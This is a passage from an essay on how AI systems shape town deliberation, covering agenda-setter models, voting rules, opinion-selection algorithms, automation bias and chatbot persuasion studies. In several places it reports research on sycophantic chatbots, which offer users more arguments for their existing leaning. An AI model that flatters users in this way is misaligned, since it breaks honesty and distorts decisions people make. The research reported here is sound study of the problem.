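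The setter may have good intentions. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind people like school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that their service deserves more money. They also assumed that the setter knows what voters want. That was a strong assumption in 1978, but a system that predicts each person's ballot makes it more realistic. An officer could test drafts against those predictions until he found the most built-up plan that would still pass.

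Voters' ignorance makes matters worse. Lupia (1992) identified conditions under which a monopoly over proposals, combined with any uncertainty among voters, leaves them to choose between the status quo and the agenda setter's favourite policy. Neither need be close to what most of them want. A setter has little reason to offer a compromise that voters can't recognise, and residents who know a plan only through an AI system's two-line summary might not recognise one.

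These figures are better read as limits than as forecasts. The 1978 model leaves out bargaining, coalitions and repeated votes, any of which could help the councillors resist. Rosenthal himself acknowledged in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

### The order of the votes

Richard McKelvey's 1976 theorem concerns decisions with several dimensions, such as how much to build, where to build it and what rents to charge. Majority preferences on such decisions usually form cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When they do, someone who controls the order of the votes can lead a group from any starting point to any outcome, as long as members vote on each proposal without considering later votes.

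An example from Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, needs only three voters and four options. Dressed up as a dispute about the rail yard, it gives the residents these preferences, with the best first:

- Ada: park, warehouse, offices, flats
- Ben: offices, flats, park, warehouse
- Cal: flats, park, warehouse, offices

Three residents, Ada, Ben and Cal, are voting on what to build. The current plan is a park, but the chair wants a warehouse. She first proposes replacing the park with flats, and Ben and Cal vote for them. She then proposes offices, which beat the flats with votes from Ada and Ben. Finally, she proposes the warehouse, which beats the offices with votes from Ada and Cal. After three majority votes, the group has chosen a warehouse, although all three residents prefer the park.

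Earlier theorists found that voters who think ahead can limit a chair who must announce the whole sequence of proposals in advance. In this example, she could then get the offices but not the warehouse. In Ali and colleagues' model, she chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote, and she gets the warehouse even when voters foresee everything. With three rounds to go, Ada and Cal know that accepting the flats will lead to the warehouse. They vote for the flats anyway because they know that refusing would lead to the offices in the remaining two rounds, and both of them like the offices even less.

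This works only if every plan except the chair's favourite has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues show that, in the standard model of policy choice, this condition almost always holds with three or more dimensions and usually fails with one or two. A chair therefore gains by bundling separate issues. Other researchers have found that her power shrinks a great deal if talks can go on for ever, so she also gains from a deadline.

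A system that redrafts proposals after each round of votes has the flexibility that the chair needs to steer the outcome, but she also needs a favourite to steer towards. The Habermas Machine searches for statements that members will endorse, without a target outcome, so the comparison applies only if the people who run it set one. Its users can also still choose the first winner at the end, a safeguard that Ada, Ben and Cal lacked. In a last vote between the warehouse and the park, the park would have won.

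### The rule for counting

Even if everyone sees the same list and votes once, the winner can depend on how the organisers count. Suppose nine residents rank three plans for the yard, where A is flats, B is a mixture of flats and park, and C is a park:

- Four rank them A, B, C.
- Three rank them C, B, A.
- Two rank them B, C, A.

Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, A wins with four votes. Instant runoff eliminates B, which has the fewest first choices, and passes its two votes to C, which then beats A by five to four. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, chooses B. More residents prefer B to A (five to four) and B to C (six to three), and as *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (2026) notes, the Schulze method always selects an option that beats every other head to head, if there is one. Whether the town gets flats, a park or some of both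 depends on the voting rule, even though the nine residents' preferences stay the same.

Most people would probably say B deserves to win here. But rules like Schulze's can also let a small majority override everyone else, according to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). In its example, a language model writes 99 neutral summaries and one summary that insults a minority. Members see the neutral ones as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, so the Schulze method picks it. The method's protection against near-identical drafts is useful when machines write the options, but here it makes the 99 neutral summaries count for no more than one.

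Chooi and colleagues would give groups a veto in proportion to their size. If 30 per cent of members all rank the same 70 per cent of the options above a statement, that statement cannot win. One way to do this is to let members take turns striking out the option they like least. Any group with more than 1 per cent of the members could block the insult, because they would all rank 99 per cent of the drafts above it. For the nine residents, the veto leads to B again, since the five who put A last can block A and the four who put C last can block C.

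The researchers compared several voting rules using preferences that ChatGPT simulated for imaginary people. Plurality and Schulze sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the veto standard. Because the voters were simulated, the results are better evidence of how the rules can behave than of how often a real town would get such an outcome.

A proportional veto still leaves power with whoever writes the list, because a group can block only a share of the options in proportion to its size. If the language model wrote mostly insulting drafts, the minority could not veto them all. Chooi and colleagues accept that members must find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable, and in their experiments the language model wrote from the perspective of randomly chosen members.

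The drafting matters even more because people see so few of the drafts. Chooi and colleagues explain that members in the Habermas Machine experiments ranked four statements, each of which had won a simulated election among 16 drafts, and never saw the other 60. Tessler and colleagues say in their later essay that the designers did nothing to ensure the drafts were diverse beyond preventing exact duplicates.

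### Does it look objective?

A resident who reads that a computer found the statement with the most support is unlikely to ask which rule it used. Joshua Cohen, whose model of deliberation leaves the agenda to the members, and Henrik Kugelberg raised this worry in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to a short summary by MINT Research, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suggest that people may trust the Habermas Machine because they misunderstand its design choices, such as its ranking method or how developers tuned its models. They ask for research on how the appearance of objectivity affects the outcome.

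The worry has some basis. The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they saw these as more impartial than the human mediators'. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* describes how often people present AI as neutral, and mentions judges and police officers who defended predictive algorithms as a way to reduce bias. It defines "mechanical objectivity" as reaching an outcome by standard rules, without anyone's personal judgement. The Schulze count fits this definition, since the same ballots always give the same result, but choosing the Schulze method requires personal judgement, and in the example of the nine residents that choice settles whether the park gets built.

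But people don't always assume that a machine is neutral. In the experiment reported in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, participants discussed their beliefs with a language model that the researchers labelled as either an AI or a human. Those who saw the AI label thought it less neutral than those who saw the human label did, by about half a standard deviation. Among those who saw the AI label, people who generally regard machines as objective thought it more neutral than the others did. So Cohen and Kugelberg's explanation may be true of some participants, but nobody has yet tested it on the Habermas Machine.

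### Who writes the questions and picks the opinions

All the drafts answer a question that somebody has already chosen. A language model generated the questions for the Habermas Machine experiments, but people chose the examples it worked from and made the final decision on which questions to keep. Palomo Hernández therefore goes too far in concluding that the AI system was in charge of the political agenda. People removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments or extremist views, though groups still discussed divisive subjects such as asylum and Brexit. Removing such questions is a sensible precaution in an experiment, but it would be a serious power in a town, where the questions that make people angriest may also be the ones they most need to discuss.

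The form of the questions probably matters more than who wrote them. "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" offers one change from the status quo, much as an agenda setter does. Participants can reply however they like, and a good group statement may add conditions, but the discussion starts from that proposal. A town that asks "Should the yard become housing?" has chosen to measure everyone's opinion by how much they support housing.

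Organisers of large consultations must also decide which opinions to pass on, because nobody can read them all. Suppose the sixty residents submit opinions and mark the ones they approve of, and the council wants three for its report. Thirty-five residents approve of three differently worded calls for flats, fifteen approve of a park, and the other ten approve of a place for teenagers. Just over half of the first two groups, and six of the ten in the third, also approve of an opinion that the site should be clean and safe.

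An algorithm that picks the opinions with the most approvals will choose the three calls for flats, and 25 residents will find nothing in the report that they support. One designed to cover as many people as possible will pick flats, a park and a place for teenagers, so everyone will find something they support. One that ranks opinions by consensus between the groups will put "clean and safe" first, because every other opinion has no support in at least two of the groups.

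Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared strategies of this kind on real consultations from Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on a few written by others. No strategy was best on every democratic criterion. They warn that looking for consensus can flatten conflicts and erase minority views. Their own algorithm achieved the best compromise between representation and variety. It matches people to opinions in equal-sized groups, as in generative social choice, and also avoids redundant picks. It did best when selecting about one to five opinions. They also say that organisers usually don't tell participants how the software selects opinions.

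Remesh users vote on only a small share of the opinions, so a model predicts their other votes before the selection begins. A resident's predicted vote could therefore help put an opinion in the report, or keep it out, even if the resident never read that opinion.

Consensus-seeking has become a common choice. Wichers points out that Polis is designed to let divisive views become less prominent, which is useful for a town that wants a starting point for agreement but less useful for one that needs to know what its residents disagree about.

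### Do AI suggestions narrow the choice?

Language models learn what people usually say, so they might also tend to suggest what people usually want. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested this with the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans followed. For each person, GPT-4o made fifty choices, each between two of those pages. Without any information about the person, it tended to choose popular pages. Giving it a profile of the person weakened that tendency but also narrowed the range of topics it chose. Most of these effects were small.

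In a second experiment, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. Some saw the catalogue in random order and others in an order ChatGPT chose. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were. When a generic AI agent chose for them, the selection became much more mainstream. But when the agent had a profile of the person, its choices were less mainstream than the person's own, so delegating to an agent does not inevitably narrow the selection.

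This suggests that sorting a list people can see in full influences them much less than choosing for them. But Matz and colleagues compared how unusual and varied the choices were, and the order could still have affected *which* films people picked. Browsing films is also more fun than reading planning proposals. Few residents will scroll through two thousand comments, so for most of them a low rank may have the same effect as an omission.

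An AI system can also leave out options because it misunderstands the request. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation and gets one from a political science journal. In the paper's mathematical model, an adviser that misreads a list may ignore some of the options on it or recommend something that isn't there. A council that asks for "community uses" of the yard may never find out that the system took this to mean libraries and clinics. Checking past advice offers limited reassurance, because Kops and Tsakas prove that every recommendation can match what a person wants even though the system's underlying preferences differ from hers.

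### One model, many towns

When many towns use the same AI model, an idea it leaves off the list may go unconsidered in all of them. Suppose twenty towns each have a disused rail yard, and each town's clerk has a 90 per cent chance of leaving a youth centre off the list. If the clerks work independently, the chance that all twenty leave it off is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. In the other 88 per cent of cases, at least one town considers it, and the others may hear about it and copy it. If all twenty towns instead use one model with the same 90 per cent chance of leaving the idea off, and it either lists the idea for every town or for none, the chance that no town considers it is 90 per cent.

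Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, call this risk a monoculture of advice. They borrow the idea from work on algorithms that screen people or projects, which found that many decision-makers can end up worse off by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any of them alone. The seriousness of the problem will depend on how few companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, how much users' prompts vary and how closely people follow the advice. Experiments on writing already show a similar pattern, in which AI help improves individual stories but makes them more alike.

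Twenty towns would write different prompts and receive different comments from their residents. Models also disagree more than the word "monoculture" suggests. When six AI juries judged the same entries for Newspeak House's *The Political Technology Awards*, they picked six different winners. Some juries used a single company's model and others a mixture, and their stated confidence ranged from 42 to 95. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one awards committee's overnight run. But if the result is typical, a town that chooses its own model to avoid a monoculture could also be determining what it builds, probably in a procurement meeting that no resident attends.

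### What happens when people can amend

None of this shows that towns should go back to having clerks write the proposals. Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setters were people, as were the facilitators who merged the proposals at the European Citizens' Panels. If the council switches off its AI system, an official will write the six proposals and may favour one of them, while the AI system might at least read every comment.

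An AI system can also add options to the list. In their essay, Tessler and colleagues suggest that a mediator could propose a concrete plan that no participant had raised, perhaps as a deliberate provocation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can show people alternatives they would not have considered, and that it may give marginalised users access to new resources. For the three councillors, a machine that added a 50 per cent plan to the officer's list would immediately end his monopoly on proposals.

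Supporters also offer the more general reassurance that people may amend or reject whatever the machine proposes. The setter model suggests that the right to amend matters much more than the right to reject. The councillors could reject the officer's plan and still got 85. When they could also amend it, the result returned to 50.

Users of the Habermas Machine have partial control of the list, since they can criticise the winning statement but cannot write the next version themselves. A youth worker who wants a sentence about teenagers, for example, can ask for one but has no way to make the group vote on it.

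Free amendment brought the councillors back to 50 because they disagreed only about how much to build. If they also disagree about rents and about who may use the site in the evening, there may be no plan that beats all the others, and any winning plan could then lose to another amendment. Somebody has to decide when to stop, and whoever does gains some of the setter's power.

### When people change their minds

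The models of agenda-setting assume that what people want is fixed. Ada, Ben and Cal never talk to one another, and no councillor changes her ideal figure. The assumption is reasonable for a referendum on a school budget, but it fits deliberation badly because one purpose of deliberating is to give people a chance to change what they want.

Hearing from residents before the vote can change the outcome more than anything the officer could do to the wording of his plan. Suppose the councillor who preferred 50 per cent listens to them and decides that building on 30 per cent of the yard would be enough. The most that can now pass is 2 × 30 − 10, or 50 per cent, so the officer's plan for 85 per cent fails. If she had instead heard from young families looking for homes and moved up to 60 per cent, the officer could have built on the whole site.

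Discussion can also change what the vote is about. The youth worker wants to know where teenagers can go in the evening. She has no ideal percentage, and a plan's position on a scale from 10 to 90 doesn't answer her question. Nobody in the setter model can say that the scale is the wrong one, but people in a real meeting can drop the percentages and take up her question.

When deliberation changes people's opinions, the person running it can influence the outcome without changing the list of options. *Unleashing the transformative power of deliberation with contextual citizens* presents a mathematical model of such a deliberation, in which a facilitator decides who presents a view and which citizens should try thinking in its terms. Only the citizens who try this reconsider their own opinions. The model assumes that the facilitator is benevolent and that everyone follows his recommendations.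 If he were not benevolent, he could get the result he wanted by choosing the right speakers.

An AI system that picks which comments the sixty residents read before their first meeting does part of this facilitator's job. So does a system that writes group statements, since people's views shifted after they read the Habermas Machine's statements. The researchers found no sign that bias in the statements caused those shifts, but they had no stake in the answers, unlike a council with a half-signed contract for flats. Whether the youth worker's idea succeeds may then depend less on its place among the six than on whether anyone invites her to speak before the residents see the proposals.

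## Do people defer to a machine's ranking when values are at stake?

A resident who can see and amend the full list of proposals may still vote for the flats because the system ranked them first. Psychologists have studied this kind of deference since the early 1990s as automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and contrary evidence too little. Most of their research has involved pilots and doctors facing questions that have a right answer. There may be no right answer to what a rail yard should be used for, so it isn't clear that residents will defer in the same way.

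### In the cockpit and the clinic

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite contrary information, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no warning. Suppose the residents have settled on housing and a system ranks the builders' bids. They would make an error of commission if they accepted the top bid even though the references in the same folder describe two unfinished estates. They would make an error of omission if they overlooked an oil tank marked on the site survey because the system didn't flag it.

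Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a pilot who follows a bad automated instruction is biased only if contrary evidence is within reach, and otherwise has just made a mistake. They describe a 1992 flight simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of them did, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. In the 2003 Iraq war, crews of the American Patriot missile system acted on its threat classifications and hit two friendly aircraft, killing three people, even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

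Medical researchers found the same pattern when 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. On the simpler cases, wrong advice raised errors of omission by a third and errors of commission by two-thirds, compared with no advice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who review the evidence for governments in the *International AI Safety Report*, say that more recent AI tools have not ended the problem. They add that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

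To measure the bias, researchers need to know what people would have decided alone. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then to repeat the estimates after a two-week break with an AI system's figure beside each image. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone accepted a wrong suggestion. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. In another 29 estimates, the expert improved by following the AI, and the experts performed better overall with it than without it. Time pressure didn't make the harmful cases more common, but it made the errors larger.

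Another measure, the weight of advice, shows how far people move. If *I* is someone's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

If an expert first estimates 40 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, though family doctors who assessed cancer risk with AI gave the AI's advice 0.54. In a related analysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's figure influenced the pathologists nearly as much as their own first estimate. Splitting the difference with a well-meaning, independent adviser is usually sensible, so this influence can be called a bias only if we know that the advice deserved less weight.

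### Why people defer

Limited attention, an early explanation for the bias, can't be the whole explanation. A pilot who has to fly the aircraft and watch a dozen displays may leave some of the watching to the machine, but people with only one task, such as reading a heart trace, also show the bias.

Many psychologists think people use a machine's advice as a mental shortcut that saves them the effort of checking. Others think people trust machines too much. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted an automated aid more after hearing why it might make mistakes, even though the researchers had told them it made twice as many errors as they did. An experiment that Bengio and colleagues report supports both explanations. Its 2,784 participants, who labelled data with AI help, were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they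 had a favourable attitude to AI.

Jovchevski and colleagues use these explanations to separate weak from strong automation bias. A resident who never opens the folder of references shows the weak form, which is a kind of negligence. She shows the strong form if she reads the references, concludes that the builder is unreliable, and still votes for that builder because the system ranked it first.

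The pathology study is cited as an example of strong bias, but the experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. A trust game gives better evidence. Players looked at another person's record and judged how likely that person was to cooperate. Among players who thought it very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, but 44 per cent did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

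### Three experiments on Dutch school boards

The trust game suggests that the label "AI" by itself influences people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, looked for the same effect in government and did not find it.

Participants played members of a Dutch school board that had three teachers on trial contracts and could keep only two. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting the teacher's performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to trust the score or the evaluation. The table gives the share who followed the score by letting the lowest-scoring teacher go.

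| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Among the citizens, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants were significantly *less* likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the human experts.

The civil servants had a recent reason to distrust algorithms. Dutch tax officials had used one that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the civil servants took the survey that February. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller, at 6.9 against 8.8 per cent, and not statistically significant.

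It is a little too simple to say, as summaries often do, that these results show no automation bias. Every participant saw a score, so the experiments compare two sources of advice and can't show how much a score sways people compared with having none. The contrary evidence was also in the same small table, so ignoring it saved no effort. Participants had read that the score was 95 per cent accurate, so those who rejected it may have trusted it too little. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that officials will always follow a computer's advice.

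Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people follow advice selectively, when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname for half the participants and a typical Dutch name for the rest. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent let her go when she had the Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had the Dutch name. The source of the score, an algorithm or people, made no significant difference. The civil servants, tested after the scandal, were less likely to let her go when she had the Moroccan surname.

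Selective deference could easily affect decisions about goals. A resident who already thinks teenagers cause trouble may treat a low rank for a youth worker's idea as proof that the idea is bad, then dismiss the same system when it ranks her own favourite last. A study that looked only for blind obedience would miss this pattern.

### When there is no right answer

All these studies have something to check the advice against: the engine that is on fire, the true share of tumour cells, or the personnel officer's report. Suppose a resident arrives wanting a park, reads the ranking and leaves wanting flats. To count this as a harmful change, as in the pathology study, someone would have to know that she was right to want the park. The weight of advice can measure how far she moved, but not how far she should have. Over-trust means trusting a system beyond its abilities, and nobody knows how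 to measure a system's ability to choose a town's goals.

She could be wrong about things such as the rents or what her own principles imply. But once she has those right, there may be no correct choice between the park and the flats. Automation bias in the usual sense would then be impossible to detect, and perhaps to define.

Jovchevski and colleagues suggest a way round this problem. They think strong automation bias wrongs people through the deference itself as well as through the errors it causes. They argue first that it can make people act against their own beliefs. In their example, a radiologist sees a ragged growth in a heavy smoker's lung and knows that the growth's shape and the smoking are both warning signs, but still sends the patient home because the system classed the growth as harmless. This shows a loss of autonomy only if he is confident in his own judgement. If he is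 unsure and sincerely trusts the system more, his action fits his beliefs. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that his trust should at least fall as the system makes more mistakes. That reply doesn't help much with goals, because a system that recommends goals may never make a mistake that anyone can identify.

Their next argument, that people who keep deferring may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide, applies better to questions of value. Institutions encourage this when they require a written justification for departing from the system's advice but not for accepting it. Skills can also fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours unaided within months of getting AI support. A resident who thinks "who am I to argue with something that has read two thousand comments?" has lost some of their sense of being entitled to decide,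 whether or not the flats are a good idea.

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that people who make high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise their own judgement. These decision-makers owe the people affected reasons that bear on the case. The fact that a system is usually reliable is a reason to trust it, but it isn't a reason for the decision itself. This argument is close to Lafont's objection to deferring to majorities, and it applies fully to goals. The town invited sixty residents to weigh what the yard could be for, and they haven't done that if they only pass on the ranking.

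Jovchevski and colleagues still accept that deferring to a system can be rational when it reliably outperforms people on tasks they cannot check. That exception makes sense for drainage calculations. It is much harder to apply to goals, because someone would first have to define what it means to outperform the residents at choosing them.

### Testing a recommendation without knowing the answer

Even when nobody can say whether a recommendation is correct, it is possible to test how well it holds up. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose four tests for a model that has to choose between two options. In the rail yard case they might go like this:

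1. Ask the same question several times. If the model sometimes chooses flats and sometimes a park, its recommendation has no warrant.
2. Change something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. If the answer changes, the recommendation again has no warrant.
3. Add realistic details, such as contaminated soil or a town with many young families. If the answer now changes, the warrant is conditional.
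4. Move to a related question, such as a disused site in another town. If the answer changes only here, the warrant is basic. If it never changes, the warrant is strong.

Vardi and Sedoc ran the tests on 100 choices covering 22 topics. In all seven models they tested, independent human judges tended to agree more on recommendations with stronger warrant, and the relationship was significant in six. The tests also captured information missing from the models' own stated confidence.

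These tests can help residents identify some cases where they shouldn't defer to a model about goals. Nobody should follow a ranking that flips when the proposals appear in a different order, whatever the yard is for. Passing the tests is weaker evidence, because a model with a fixed preference for housing would choose flats every time and earn a strong warrant. The link with human agreement is also less useful than it looks, because residents need help most on questions where people disagree. And for a decision about one site, an answer that changes with local details may be better than one that doesn't.

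### Advice on moral questions

Experimenters can't score answers about goals as right or wrong, so they usually measure whether advice changes people's views and whether the change lasts. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one version of GPT-4o that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from what would do the most good overall. They had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, participants discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

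In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a benefit that outweighs the harm, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other half, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both count against the act. If *c* is the share of conflicting dilemmas in which someone rejects the act, and *a* is the share of the others, the standard formulas are *U* = *a* − *c* for concern with consequences and *D* = *c* / (1 − *U*) for attachment to rules. Someone who rejects the act in 40 per cent of the conflicting dilemmas and 90 per cent of the others has a *U* of 0.5 and a *D* of 0.8.

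Each chatbot moved people towards the kind of reasoning it used. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and 0.98 in concern with consequences, which are large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

In another experiment, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas either alone or with one of the chatbots, then rated 11 new policies that a local government might adopt, including compulsory organ donation, legal euthanasia and limits on gun ownership. The chatbots had not tried to persuade anyone about these policies. The rule-based chatbot increased people's attachment to rules, which in turn appeared to lower their support for ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The other chatbot had no such effect. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer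 to leave things as they are, while people who care about consequences can still disagree about what those will be.

The evidence about policies is weaker than the evidence about dilemmas because the researchers could randomly assign chatbots but not attachment to rules. A town is also unlikely to use a chatbot built to push a single moral theory. But if the effect is real, a system that tended to talk about duties and risks could turn residents against all six proposals without criticising any of them.

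This may not be deference. The participants argued with the chatbots, and Lyu and colleagues think the lasting effects show that people accepted the arguments. But people who hear only one side can be sincerely persuaded without deliberating well. The distinction between persuasion and deference also matters for ranked lists, which often come with few reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment with 18 moral dilemmas in which an AI's recommendations changed people's judgements less when it gave no reasons. When it gave reasons, the AI influenced people about as much as social pressure from other people did.

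That is somewhat reassuring for people who worry about rankings, and it fits other evidence that people distrust machines on moral matters. But reasons do not always make people think harder. For example, the aid that explained its own mistakes gained trust by doing so. A resident who reads a fluent paragraph in favour of the flats may weigh the argument, or may only conclude that the system is competent.

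### Whose advice people want, and what they do with it

People look for more than agreement in a machine's advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 people about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. Suppose a parent who puts family first is wondering whether to take a promotion. One adviser tells her to refuse it because being there for her children matters most. Another tells her to refuse it because that keeps her free for a bigger offer later. The third tells her to accept it because the extra money will help her care for her children.

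Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. It got 40 per cent of the choices, and the other two about 30 per cent each. This preference faded when participants thought about using the advisers for new tasks. They also became warier as the adviser's power grew, with 12 per cent refusing all three for a consultation and 38 per cent refusing all three when the adviser would act on their behalf.

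The residents might likewise welcome an AI's case against their favourite plan and still object to letting it choose. But Park and colleagues measured which adviser people picked, not whether they followed its advice. The questionnaire also only predicted which decision people's values would favour, so some may already have preferred the "opposite" one.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment on charitable giving with 572 participants. Those making the decision entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People liked the AI's advice better than the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. Liking a machine's advice is therefore poor evidence that people defer to it, at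 least in a single decision about their own money.

### Learning or deferring?

When advice does change people's minds, they may simply have learned something. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied how AI conversations affect many kinds of choice. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money, sharing three dollars with a stranger, or judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to their final choice.

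The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the sycophancy would drive people further apart. A chatbot instructed to be even more flattering had a weaker effect but did not clearly push people apart.

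Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, or between tasks with a correct answer and matters of preference. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that people were learning. On matters of preference, confidence rose by about the same amount, but nobody could check whether the choices had improved. People may move closer together because they learn the same relevant facts or because they all defer to the same model. The accuracy figures help to distinguish these explanations for tax bills, but not for the three dollars, and they couldn't for the rail yard.

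*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the changes in opinion that AI conversations produce with those produced by Fishkin's deliberative polls, which combine balanced briefings with group discussion. The polls are meant to provide a standard that doesn't need a correct answer, since people who can't agree which way opinion *should* move may still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to move it.

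In one study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals, 65 in all, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots themselves. The rest talked about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinion on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls on the same questions, while the travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, although participants found some much more enjoyable than others.

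Deliberative polls had also reduced the spread of opinion and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans. After the AI conversations, however, the spread grew slightly, though not significantly more than in the travel group, and the gap stayed the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, but Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot was sycophantic too, and the views of people who used it still converged. Perhaps views are harder to change when party loyalties are involved than when people are deciding how to split three dollars.

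*DeliberationBench* is good evidence that talking to an AI doesn't normally distort people's political views. It is weaker evidence about whether people deferred to the AI, because AI conversations and deliberative polls can move opinion in the same direction for different reasons. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers not to train models to match the polls. Deliberative polls aren't neutral either, since someone has to write the briefings. AI conversations also leave out other people who would have to live with the result, which may be why the parties came no closer.

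### From facts to ends

We can't reliably predict how often residents will let a machine choose their goals from how often pilots or pathologists follow bad advice. People seem more suspicious of machines on moral questions, and a recommendation without arguments sways them less. In the cases where their moral views shifted a great deal, they had discussed the arguments at length. None of the experiments described so far gave people a ranked list of goals for a place where they live. Researchers could test this quite easily by showing groups the same six proposals in different orders, with and without an AI label, and checking whether the votes followed the ranking.

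Some causes of automation bias probably carry over to questions about values. Checking a ranking against two thousand comments is hard work whatever the question, and residents who are tired by the third weekend will look for a shortcut. Trust in the machine's expertise should carry over less, as long as people notice that the question is about values.

People may defer to a machine on values without noticing. A resident who would never ask a computer what her town should care about may accept its prediction that 61 per cent of her neighbours will support the flats, and treat the matter as settled. She has deferred only on a question of fact, but because the ranking was built on a particular view of the goal, her deference settles the goal too.

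Officials can also defer without trusting the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software could predict behaviour but preferred to use it because it lowered their professional risk. A councillor who chooses the top-ranked plan can point to the ranking if the flats turn out badly, but if she chooses the youth worker's idea and it fails, she will have to explain why she ignored the system. Experiments in which people answer privately and face no voters afterwards can't measure that pressure.

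## Do group members still reason with one another?

A resident can change her mind while talking to a chatbot at home without answering to anyone, but on the panel she and her fifty-nine neighbours have to answer one another. Researchers have begun to test how AI affects that exchange. The systems they use range from ones that only ask people questions before they meet to agents that talk for them.

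### Questions before the meeting

Revel and Pénigaud proposed the AI reflector only as a design. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) have since built the part that questions people and tested whether it improves the discussion that follows.

The experiment involved 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group had one of three policies to discuss: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, making people work to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Everyone first read a short neutral briefing and gave an opinion. For the next seven minutes, some people talked to the reflector, some wrote down their thoughts alone, and some watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed its policy in an anonymous text chat.

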